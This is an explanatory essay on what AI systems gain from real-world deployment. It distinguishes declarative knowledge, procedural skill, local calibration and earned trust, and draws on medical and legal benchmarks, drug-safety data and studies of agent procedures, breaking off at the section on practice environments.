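# What AI gains from deployment: knowledge, skill, local calibration and earned trust

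## The claim that AI must learn from use, and the four things use supplies

Deployment is the use of an AI system on real cases, where its outputs have consequences. Deployment experience is what the system, or the people who judge it, gain from that use. It matters in a long-running argument about how fast AI will spread. People who expect slow progress in medicine, driving or law often say that AI must first gain experience in those fields, much as a new doctor or driver does. People who expect fast progress answer that current models have already learned from more text than any professional could read in a lifetime.

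"Experience" covers several things. A doctor with twenty years of practice knows more facts than a student, does the work better, has a good sense of how common each disease is among her own patients, and has a track record colleagues can check. An AI system might get the facts from books and still have no track record. How long AI needs to gain experience in a given field depends on which of these it lacks, since some take far longer to acquire than others.

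### The argument from the feedback loop

The best-known version of the claim is in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect the economic effects of AI to unfold over decades. The essay distinguishes AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots, from the applications that companies build with them and from the adoption of those applications. They argue that methods can improve very fast while applications and adoption lag. They call the causes of this lag "speed limits", which restrict how fast AI can improve or spread in a domain, however capable the models become.

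The argument about applications compares AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its games produced data that improved the program, which then played better games. Losing a game harmed no one, so the loop could run as fast as the computers allowed, and AlphaZero passed the best human players within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, where they collected better data, which engineers used to improve the technology again. But a car's mistakes can kill people, so safety limited how much each round of the loop could expand on the last, and the process took more than two decades.

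A made-up case shows how strongly that limit can bind. Suppose a developer dares only to double its fleet each year. Going from ten cars to ten thousand then takes about ten years, even if the engineers fix every fault on the day they find it. A developer with a faithful simulator could run the ten thousand cars at once. (An objection in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, which would put the blame on how much data AI needs and not on the road.)

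Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument beyond cars. Booking travel and answering customers are much less dangerous than driving, but errors are still serious enough to make it awkward to let software learn by trial and error. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, and privacy rules restrict what it can share, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the loop to run separately in each sector and sometimes in each organization. New scientific and social knowledge may require experiments on people, which societies will not let AI developers scale up at will.

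Narayanan made this point in a slide deck that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*: "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." The slide's heading is that adoption puts a speed limit on innovation. If a product improves mainly through use, slow adoption slows its improvement. This reverses the usual order, in which a product becomes good and people then adopt it.

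Narayanan has described what evidence would count against the claim. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, discussed software that books travel. Narayanan did not think programmers would always have to write rules for unusual situations by hand. A system could learn to handle them, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organizations. Cotra asked what would follow if skills learned from games, computer code and simulations, where data is easy to collect, carried over to messier work. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer of this kind, or truly convincing simulations, would weigh heavily against the speed limit. He added that the consequences of errors matter separately from the difficulty of collecting data. A tool that drafts a research report can be useful while it still makes mistakes, because a reader can discard the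 draft, but a shopping agent with the same error rate spends somebody's money.

The claim that AI must learn from use is easy to confuse with a second claim. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that effects on society will stay gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because many of the limits lie outside the systems. That could be true even of a system with nothing left to learn. A critic replied in the 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and is little evidence about the technology they are adopting. The reply has some force against the claim about outside limits, but it doesn't address the feedback loop, which concerns what the system itself has yet to learn.

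### How a language model learns, and when it stops

Whether AI has to learn from use depends partly on what it can learn beforehand. A language model is a network with a vast number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model predicts what comes next in passages from a very large body of text and other recorded data, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model gains a great deal of knowledge, because learning some chemistry helps it predict the next line of a chemistry textbook.

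Developers then train the model by reinforcement learning, which is practice with feedback. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure changes its weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from automatically checking whether the answer is right or the program passes its tests. In other areas, it can come from people's ratings. Most of this practice takes place before release, on exercises where a wrong answer harms nobody. Narayanan's two lines leave out that a model can learn a good deal by doing before it has any users, if someone can build exercises close enough to the real work.

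A model can also use information in its prompt, the material a user supplies with a request, without any change to its weights. The prompt might include a hospital's treatment guidelines or a patient's whole record. The model can also pick up a pattern from a few worked examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The context window is the limit on how much material fits. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explanatory article from early 2026, put the largest windows at one to two million tokens and equated two million with about 25 novels.

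The comparison with a human newcomer starts to fail at deployment. A doctor cannot help learning from her patients, but a leading model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in service, as Transformer explained, so a user's praise or correction does not change them. Keeping the weights fixed makes sense because malicious users could otherwise teach a model to misbehave, and new training tends to overwrite what a network learned earlier.

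Lessons from use can still reach a system if someone arranges it. Developers can collect records of how the model performed and use them to train the next version. The model can also keep written notes for itself or a later version to read. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on Substack, works through an example with a context window of a million tokens. Each task needs about 500,000 tokens, which leaves 500,000 for notes. If each task produces 1,000 tokens of notes and the model does ten tasks a day, the space lasts 50 days. By then a new version may be ready to take over the notes and compress them. The notes carry over only what the model can put into words, which may not include what made it better at the job.

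### The case that a well-read model lacks little

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the opposing view in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Amodei said that a pretrained model knows more than he does about samurai history, baseball and electronics, and that this breadth alone might make models better at everything. He expects models to generalize from practice as they did from reading. Early language models trained on a narrow range of text handled other kinds of text poorly, and models began to generalize once developers trained them on a broad sweep of the internet. He thinks developers therefore need only enough variety in the exercises for the model to generalize again, rather than an exercise for every skill.

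Amodei's second point was about learning on the job. A programmer who joins a company may need six months to understand its code, while a model can read the code into its context window and start work. He said that lack of a year's experience at the company is not high on the list of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He described in-context learning as a little weaker and more short-term than human learning, with a million tokens equal to perhaps days of human learning. He thought that broad training and in-context learning together might be enough for AI to match human experts in every field.

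Patel was not persuaded. He employs video editors, who spend months learning his taste and what his audience likes. When he asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does a job he rated seven out of ten, and he has no lasting way to help it improve as he would with an employee. He suspected that programming is a special case because the codebase is a written record of the work, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that, for video editing, a sufficiently capable model could study past edits, read the audience's comments and question the staff.

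The two men differ less than it first appears. Both accept that a newcomer needs local information, but they disagree about how much of it somebody has already recorded and how much of the rest a model could find out by asking. Their disagreement is about facts and skill, but a newcomer at a hospital needs more than those.

### A physician at a new hospital

When a physician with fifteen years of practice moves to a hospital in another city, she brings her medical knowledge, such as which drugs interact and which symptoms point to a blood clot. She also brings her skill, and can examine a frightened patient or place a difficult line on her first morning.

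She does not know this hospital's mix of patients. Suppose one in twenty patients who arrived with chest pain at her old hospital was having a heart attack, while here, where the patients are older, it is one in seven. These figures are base rates, which measure how common a condition is in a given population before anyone examines the individual case. If she keeps using the old rate, she will underestimate the chance of a heart attack, even though her medical knowledge is still correct and her manual skill is unchanged.

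Her new colleagues also have little evidence of their own about her, and American hospitals have a formal procedure for gathering it. A hospital grants each physician "privileges", which are permissions to provide particular kinds of care. The Joint Commission, which accredits many of these hospitals, requires a period of focused evaluation for every new privilege, as its *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* sets out. Certification, documented experience and reputation do not exempt anyone, and the rule also applies when a physician who has worked at the hospital for years asks to do something new. Reviewers may watch a physician work, read her charts, talk to the nurses and surgical assistants who work with her, or track infections after her procedures. Their data must include her work at that hospital, but if she practices there only occasionally, they may add records from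 another hospital.

The requirement is still in force. The Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025) lists it in the manual that took effect in January 2026, with a new number but the same expectations. Under their joint policy, Stanford Health Care and Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford appoint all new providers for a provisional period to gather "organization-specific information of current competence".

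Even if the evaluation doesn't make her a better doctor, it gives the hospital a record of her performance that it did not have before.

Put as questions about an AI system, the four things that she brings or lacks are these:

- Declarative knowledge: can the system correctly state the facts that the work depends on?
- Procedural skill: can it carry out the task successfully and repeatedly, whether or not anyone can say how?
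- Local calibration: when it gives cases at this particular place a 20% chance of some outcome, does the outcome follow in about 20% of them?
- Earned trust: do other people hold evidence that justifies relying on it for this work, chiefly a track record, meaning documented outcomes of past use under known conditions?

Knowledge and skill are part of the AI system, so it keeps them when it moves to a new setting, as the physician kept hers when she moved to the new city. A developer who copies a model's weights also copies its knowledge and skill.

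Calibration depends on both the system and the place where it is used. The same model can give accurate estimates in one hospital and poor ones in another, and its calibration can worsen within a single hospital if the patients change. Good results in a developer's own tests do not guarantee good results in use. Hospitals found that a sepsis-warning tool from the records company Epic did far worse in use than in internal validation.

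Earned trust depends on the evidence other people have. If a fire destroyed every record of the physician's career, she would be no worse a doctor, but a hospital that had never seen her work would have much less reason to rely on her. A model with fixed weights can handle a million cases without becoming more skillful, but if somebody has recorded how those cases turned out, people have far better grounds for deciding whether to use it. Self-driving cars' years on the road both improved the driving and built up the record, and the figure of two decades does not show how much of the time each one needed.

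## Declarative knowledge: what can be stated and written down

Declarative knowledge is knowledge that people can state as facts and pass on in writing. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called it "knowing that" and contrasted it with "knowing how". A pharmacist knows that two drugs interact, while a swimmer knows how to swim. Ryle wrote that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*). A teacher can convey a truth in one sentence, but a pupil learns a procedure gradually and can know it in part. Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how is a form of knowing that.

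Psychologists similarly distinguish declarative memory, which holds what a person can bring to mind, from non-declarative memory, which shows only in performance. *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory* divides declarative memory into semantic memory, for general facts such as the capitals of countries, and episodic memory, for events in the person's own life. *Cognitive foundations of organizational learning* gives the examples of a pharmacist who remembers what different drugs do and a consultant who remembers the cases she has worked on. Much of what people call experience resembles the consultant's memories. A doctor's memory of a patient who reacted badly to a drug is declarative because she could write it down, even if she never does.

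The usual evidence for the division between declarative knowledge and skill is H.M., a patient who could form no lasting new memories after brain surgery. Over three days he got better at tracing a star seen in a mirror, though he never remembered having done it before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* warns against reading too much into his case, because the experimenters told him what to do each time and he used those instructions.

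A practical test for declarative knowledge is whether someone could acquire it by reading. The maximum safe dose of a painkiller passes, as does the rate of heart attacks among patients with chest pain at a particular hospital, if someone there has measured it and written it down. Finding a vein in a dehydrated patient fails, because a student can read every description of it and still miss.

### Why pretraining supplies this kind best

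Pretraining is a form of reading, so it suits knowledge that can be learned by reading. A single sentence can state a whole fact, such as which painkillers are risky for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Textbooks, guidelines and exam notes also repeat the important facts in many wordings.

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that facts in a model's weights are hard to retrieve unless the training text presented them in diverse forms. A model that answers a question correctly may also fail when someone asks it the other way around. A model is therefore likely to be strongest on what many people have written about, and weaker on a rule that appears once in an obscure regulation.

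### Exam results in medicine and law

Professional exams are a simple way to measure how much of this knowledge models have. MedQA, a standard set of medical questions, draws on the US medical licensing exam. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (October 2026), Freyer, Glauert and colleagues gave models all 1,273 of its English test questions, each with four options, without access to search or other tools. The generative language models scored between 78.3% and 96.9%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scoring highest.

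*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared fourteen models with human experts on 3,076 items from four medical question sets. The best model scored 94.7% on MedQA, against 87% for the experts. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the experts led 90% to 83.8%. Model size mattered less than one might expect. For example, Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, scored 91.9% on MedQA, above the 86.1% that GPT-4 reached in 2023.

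They then removed the answer options and had another model grade the free-text answers. Across twelve models and three of the question sets, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop may be due to how the questions are worded, since one that asks "which of the following" can have several good answers without the list. But recognizing a right answer is also easier than recalling it, for both models and students.

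The questions are public, so a model might have memorized them. To test this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models succeeded about one time in four. On multiple-choice questions, models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on those they could reconstruct, so familiarity probably helps. But most of each model's correct answers were to questions it could not reconstruct. In *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026), three open-weight models did about as well on Japan's 2026 medical licensing exam as on the 2025 one. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 480 on the 2026 exam and 474 on the 2025 one. If the scores had depended on memorized questions, any model whose training data ended before the 2026 exam should have found that exam harder.

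In law, too, models do better at choosing an answer than at writing one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested fifteen models without internet access on 1,042 questions that legal specialists had reviewed. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. On the 737 questions that required a written answer, no model scored above about 0.45 out of 1 for correctness.

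The score mostly measures how closely the facts in an answer match those in an expert's reference answer, so a score of 45% doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were right. A model can lose marks for a correct point that the expert left out. A separate check of the statutes and rulings that the models cited gives clearer evidence of errors. Only about half of the citations were correct, and the others gave the wrong source or one that does not exist. The fifteen models did not include the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better.

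Results on other exams vary. In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models met the admission threshold for Taiwan's bar exam, but none passed the exam for judges and prosecutors. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025), most of the models tested passed all three levels of mock exams for financial analysts.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that "construct validity" means whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Exam scores are good evidence that a model can pick out correct statements across a wide range of topics. They are weaker evidence of anything beyond that, such as the skill to use a fact well with a patient, or readiness to practice, which requires still more. An exam question supplies all the relevant findings and includes the right answer among the options. Freyer and colleagues point out that real patient records may leave a decision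 unresolved, and that clinicians are not given four options to choose from. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that its questions had leaked into training data, but still concluded that multiple-choice scores are an unreliable guide to medical competence. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that high scores on sets like MedQA do not predict performance on real clinical records.

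### Gaps in the written record

Pretraining can supply only what somebody has written down. Gao and colleagues observe that written records are selective, because people write down what their community thinks worth keeping. In medicine, for example, *A data-driven pipeline to extract potential adverse drug reactions* puts the reporting rate for serious drug reactions at under 10%. Searching can't recover facts that nobody recorded, so someone has to start keeping records, or the system has to ask the people who know, as Amodei suggested a model might do with a video team's staff.

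Other facts are written down but newer than the model's training data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves hundreds of safety-related changes to drug labels every year, according to *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, and training data that ended a year ago includes none of the changes made since. One of the hardest questions in the Colombian test was about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, which Manrique and colleagues judged too recent to be in the models' training data. Only one of the fifteen models answered it correctly.

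Search and retrieval are well suited to this gap. Retrieval software finds documents that bear on a request and puts them in the prompt. This is safer than correcting a fact in the weights, which can have side effects on other facts. Retrieval also helps with documents that are old but private, or that nobody thought to supply. Two more of the hardest Colombian questions depended on a 2014 resolution that the testers had not included in the prompt, and a model given the text would have had a fair chance of answering them. Even with retrieval, commercial legal research tools gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time in a study by Magesh and colleagues (cited by Manrique and colleagues), though those tools ran on older models.

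Selective publication is harder to fix, because the documents exist but together give a false picture. Suppose twenty teams test a drug that does nothing, using the common statistical threshold at which a useless drug has a one in twenty chance of appearing to work. On average, one team will get a favorable result. If only that team publishes, the literature on the drug will consist of one positive trial. A model trained on all the published work will learn that the drug works, and a search will return the same paper. The other nineteen results can correct the picture only if they are available to the system, for example in a public register of trials. Even without those results, knowing that the nineteen trials took place would be a reason to doubt the published one.

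Reports of side effects have a related bias, because people mostly report reactions they already suspect a drug of causing, and the amount of reporting depends on how new the drug is. Consulting several models offers little protection against a distorted record if they all learned from it. When models got a Colombian multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared training text could explain that, but so could a tempting wrong option.

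### Facts that nobody has before use

All of these gaps concern facts that somebody already knows. Other facts are unknown to everyone until people start using the thing they describe. The side effects of new medicines are the best-documented example.

The main study is Downing, Shah and colleagues' *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, published in JAMA in 2017. It followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years, ending in February 2017. The researchers defined a safety event as a withdrawal over safety concerns, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) or an FDA safety communication. They found 123 events, affecting 71 of the medicines, or 32%. Only three were withdrawals, and the rest were split almost evenly between boxed warnings and safety communications. The median time from approval to a drug's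 first event was 4.2 years.

Events were nearly four times as frequent among psychiatric drugs as among others, and about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on earlier and less complete evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* looked at 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 and found later safety actions for 36 of them, at a median of 2.2 years. This share is higher than the one Downing and colleagues found, partly because it includes ordinary new label warnings, which they left out.

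Trials before approval miss these harms mainly because they are small and short. Most trials that decide an approval enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's coverage of the study. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of recording no cases. A six-month trial of any size will miss a harm that takes two years to develop. *Drug-Induced Acute Myocardial Infarction* notes that a drug on the market also reaches a broader population than its trials did, and that people take it at other doses, alongside other medicines and for conditions that nobody tested.

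Nothing had been written about most of these harms, then, at the time of approval. A model trained on every medical text in existence would have contained no more information about them than the best-informed pharmacologist had, and more could be learned only after approval.

### Whether better analysis or better biology could shorten the wait

The 4.2-year figure includes the time it took for enough patients to take the drug, for someone to notice a pattern, and for the FDA to act on it. Better analysis could shorten the last two.

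Drug safety monitoring could be much better. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* cites a review of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009, about two thirds of which relied on case reports that people had chosen to send in. Suppose 50,000 people start a drug each year and it seriously harms one in 10,000 of them, or five people a year. If one in ten cases is reported, the regulator hears of one every two years, while a system that read every patient's health record could find all five in the first year. Sometimes the evidence was already available in finished trials. Researchers who pooled trial results prompted warnings about suicidal behavior with antidepressants and heart problems with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. An AI system that combined such data earlier might have identified these risks sooner.

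But analysis still requires data from many patients. In the example, suppose the same illness also strikes five in every 50,000 people who do not take the drug. The records would then show about ten cases where five were expected. That could easily be chance, especially if the system is monitoring thousands of combinations of drug and illness. Rare conditions require far more people. *Active Vaccine Safety Surveillance* gives the example of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder with a background rate of one in 100,000. Detecting a vaccine that doubles the risk would take more than 4.7 million people. Neural tube defects affect about one birth in 1,000 in countries that do not fortify food with folate. According to *Optimizing responses to drug safety signals in pregnancy*, ruling out even a tripling of that risk requires at least 2,000 women who took the drug around conception or early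 in pregnancy. In a group of that size, about two affected births would be expected at the normal rate and six if the risk tripled.

Health records also have problems. *Comparing drug safety of hepatitis C therapies using post-market data* applied one method to voluntary reports and hospital records, and the two sources did not agree well about which harms the drugs caused. Better software might reconcile some differences, such as two databases using different terms for the same reaction, but it could not recover a reaction that neither the patient nor the doctor mentioned.

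The other way to shorten the wait is to predict harms from biology before anyone takes the drug. Minikel and Nelson (2025), in *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs*, tested one such method, which uses human genetics. A drug usually acts on a particular protein, and natural variants in the gene for that protein can show what happens when the protein works differently. If people with unusual variants tend to have irregular heartbeats, a drug that acts on the protein might cause them too. They checked which of the nearly 1.2 million possible pairs of 567 drugs and 2,094 side effects appeared on drug labels. Overall, 5.4% did, and a side effect was about twice as likely to be on the label when the genetic evidence pointed to it.

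Predictions were best for the heart and circulation, where 27.7% of the genetic warnings matched a side effect on the drug's label. For a racing heartbeat, the figure was 78% (31 of 40 drugs). Because some side effects are caused by only a few drugs, warnings about them were right much less often. More severe side effects also tended to be specific to fewer drugs, so the method was generally weak where reliable predictions would be most useful. It also cannot predict harm that a drug causes by acting on a protein other than its target. And since drug labels include harms already found in trials, the study does not show how many of the harms discovered later genetics would have predicted.

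Better models of biology may raise these figures a great deal. Even a warning that is right a quarter of the time is useful, because a company can use it to decide what to measure in its trials and which patients to watch after approval. The harm may then be found in the first year instead of the fifth. But until predictions are almost always right, doctors will still need to observe patients to know whether the drug caused the harm.

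These facts emerge only when patients use the medicine, but they can emerge without any AI system being in use. A system with years in service would not learn about a new drug's rare harms any sooner than a new system, unless its work included watching for them. Once the FDA publishes a boxed warning, a system that has never handled a case can read it the same day. The wait therefore delays medical knowledge about new drugs, including any that AI designs, but it does not put a newly built AI system at a disadvantage to an experienced doctor.

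## Procedural skill: being able to do the work

Procedural skill means repeated success across varied cases, so a single success is weak evidence of it. A student nurse who gets a needle into a vein on her first try may have been lucky, and one who can do it only on healthy young men has a narrower skill than a hospital needs. An examiner has to watch many attempts across the range of patients a hospital treats. A person can have a skill without being able to explain it. Most cyclists, for example, cannot say how they stay upright.

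An AI system could learn a skill from text, practice exercises or real use. Research on how people become skilled gives some idea of what each would have to supply.

### How practice turns rules into routines

The psychologist John Anderson gave an influential account of skill learning in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), in which a learner begins with declarative knowledge. Someone learning to drive a manual car, for example, knows that she must press the clutch, move the lever and release the clutch, and she recites these steps to herself as she goes. This is slow and leaves little attention for the road.

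With practice, the driver stops having to recall the rule, because the facts in it become part of the routine. Steps that always follow one another also merge, so changing gear becomes one action instead of three. Anderson called this process knowledge compilation. Further practice then makes the routine faster and more dependable, and the driver may eventually have to watch her own feet to explain what she does.

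Psychologists often use the power law of practice to describe how people get faster at a task. If the first attempt takes time T, attempt number N takes about T × N^−a, where a depends on the task. If a is 0.32, each doubling of practice cuts the time by about 20%, since 2^−0.32 is about 0.8. A task that takes ten minutes at first then takes 8 minutes on the second attempt, 6.4 on the fourth, 5.1 on the eighth, about 2.3 on the hundredth and 1.1 on the thousandth. The last 900 attempts together shorten the task by about 1.2 minutes, compared with 2 minutes between the first attempt and the second. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000) that the curve's exact shape comes partly from averaging many learners together. They argued that individuals follow a curve that levels off sooner, but on either curve early practice reduces the time far more than late practice.

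The formula measures practice in attempts rather than years. A person who does a job ten times a day needs a hundred working days to make a thousand attempts, while a developer can get that many in an afternoon by running a thousand copies of a model, if someone has built the exercises. The formula also covers only speed, and people can get faster at a task while still doing it badly.

### Why years on the job are not always practice

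Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that the available cues predict what happens, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback.

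Burning buildings usually show some sign before they collapse, so firefighters can learn to sense when one is about to. Public information about a company is little help in predicting its share price, because other investors have already acted on it. A stock picker with thirty years of experience may therefore be very confident but have no skill.

Both conditions also apply to machines, since reinforcement learning fails if there is no pattern to learn or if the score is wrong. Chess gave AlphaZero a perfectly regular environment and a clear result at the end of each game. Much of programming comes close, since a test can show within seconds whether a program works. Emergency medicine is harder, because a doctor who sends home a man with chest pain may never hear that he had a heart attack two days later and went to a different hospital. She can repeat that mistake for twenty years, and so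 could an AI system in the same job, unless somebody tracks down what happened to the patients.

### Talking like an expert

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do. It lies between knowing facts and having contributory expertise, which is the ability to do what the practitioners do. Collins had spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, but he could not have built or run a detector. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered technical questions about the field, and nine researchers tried to tell from the answers which man was the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two picked Collins.

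A language model learns from a great deal of practitioners' talk, so it will probably acquire this kind of expertise first. How useful that is depends on the job. A lawyer's memo and a programmer's code are text, so a system that produces the right text has done the work. But a doctor who talks well about chest pain still has to get the story from a frightened patient who doesn't know which details matter.

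### A trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested that part of the job. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in each scenario ought to consider. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

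When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than they did. People with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

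The transcripts show that the knowledge was lost at two points. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, because users often left out something important. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the relevant information. Users then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.2 conditions per conversation. About a third of these were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. In one extreme case, two people sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

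Doctors learn to ask about what a patient has not thought to mention, and these models did too little of this. But the trial had no group that talked to a human doctor, so it doesn't show how much of the loss a skilled interviewer would have prevented. Even when given every detail directly, without a user involved, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. They nearly always identified what might be wrong, but were much less often right about how urgent it was.

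The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether people who use them will do better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a smaller randomized trial with a very different result. Among 68 medical students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The two trials are compatible because medical students know which findings to report and can judge the answer they get back, so a model needs less interviewing skill to help them.

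### Skill from text

Many skills can be written down, as in a recipe, a checklist or a laboratory protocol. Since late 2025, developers have packaged such procedures for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The industry calls each package a Skill. It is a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts or worked examples. The agent reads the instructions when a task requires them, and the model's weights don't change. In Anderson's terms, the agent resembles the learner who recites the steps each time, though it reads much faster.

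*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how much written procedures help agents. It contains 87 tasks in eight fields, and most of the tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours. People with experience in the field wrote a procedure for each task, and automatic tests decided whether an agent had succeeded. The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to its tools. On average, agents passed 33.9% of the tasks without the procedures and 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

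The gains were largest in natural science, where the pass rate rose from 42.0% to 70.8%, and in media production and cybersecurity. They were smallest in software engineering and mathematics, at 11.6 and 9.7 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which they think covers programming well but specialized scientific and security work thinly. The starting scores give this explanation some support, because they were similar in natural science and mathematics, so the difference in gains doesn't merely reflect how much room each field had to improve.

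The average gain probably overstates how much a procedure would help on a randomly chosen task, because the researchers rejected tasks on which procedures made no measurable difference when they built the benchmark. Of the 87 tasks they kept, 13 went worse with a procedure, typically because it prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed. The most comprehensive documents added only 0.7 points, compared with 21.5 for those of standard length.

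A more serious objection is that the procedures gave too much away. Li and colleagues required each one to cover a class of problems and screened out any that leaked a solution, but *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that these safeguards were not enough. Its example is a task that asks for the days on which rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. The task's three procedures explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds and how to count the days, which is nearly the whole solution.

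The researchers reran 84 of the tasks while making help progressively harder to get. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 55.4% when it had to load the tailored procedures and 51.2% when it could choose whether to load them. When the researchers removed the tailored procedures and let it search 34,000 general ones, it passed 38.4%, only three points more than with no procedures. Two other models did slightly worse with the general procedures than with none. Written procedures therefore help a lot when someone who understands the job has written one for it, but at present they help little otherwise.

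Procedures seem to help mainly by making an agent's actions more consistent. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared records of agents working with and without procedures. In 65.7% of cases, the procedure did this, for example by giving the agent a dependable order of steps or a check to run at the end. It supplied a missing fact in only 4.5%. These agents mostly had the declarative knowledge already but could not reliably use it to finish the job.

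#### Procedures that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues tested whether models can write good procedures from what they have read, which would remove the need for an expert and perhaps for practice. In three of their combinations, each agent wrote its own procedures and then attempted the task with them. These agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no procedures, partly because the procedures were wrong but written with confidence. But agents also failed to find what they had written, or spent effort needed for the task on writing procedures instead, so the lower scores are weaker evidence about the quality of the procedures than they first appear.

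Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, with a design that avoids those two problems. They had procedures written in advance and put them directly into the prompt. Across 382 workplace tasks, model-written procedures often beat handcrafted ones. On data science tasks, for instance, GPT-5.4 fully solved 42% with no procedure, 47% with a handcrafted one and 55% with a model-written one. So models can write useful procedures from general knowledge, at least for common office and programming work.

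Procedures improve further when they draw on actual attempts, provided that some of the attempts succeeded. Jiang and colleagues condensed an agent's earlier runs at a set of command-line tasks into procedures, then gave it the same tasks again. One agent, running GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 59% of the tasks with no procedures, 75% with procedures drawn from five successful runs, and 52% with procedures drawn from five failures. The right method is hard to work out from failed attempts alone. The approach also required an automatic test to separate the successes from the failures.

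The lessons can also be narrow. Belikova and colleagues refined a procedure for handling PDF files on the work of project managers, and it raised scores on that work by 11.7 points. Data scientists use PDFs for other purposes, and when the researchers swapped procedures between the two roles, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that compiles procedures from a strong model's verified runs. These procedures raised the pass rates of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 points on tasks that the strong model had already attempted. The paper's main tests don't show whether the procedures also help with new tasks.

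### Skill from practice environments

Developers reveal little about the environments they train models in before release, so outsiders mostly have to judge those environments by what the resulting models can do.

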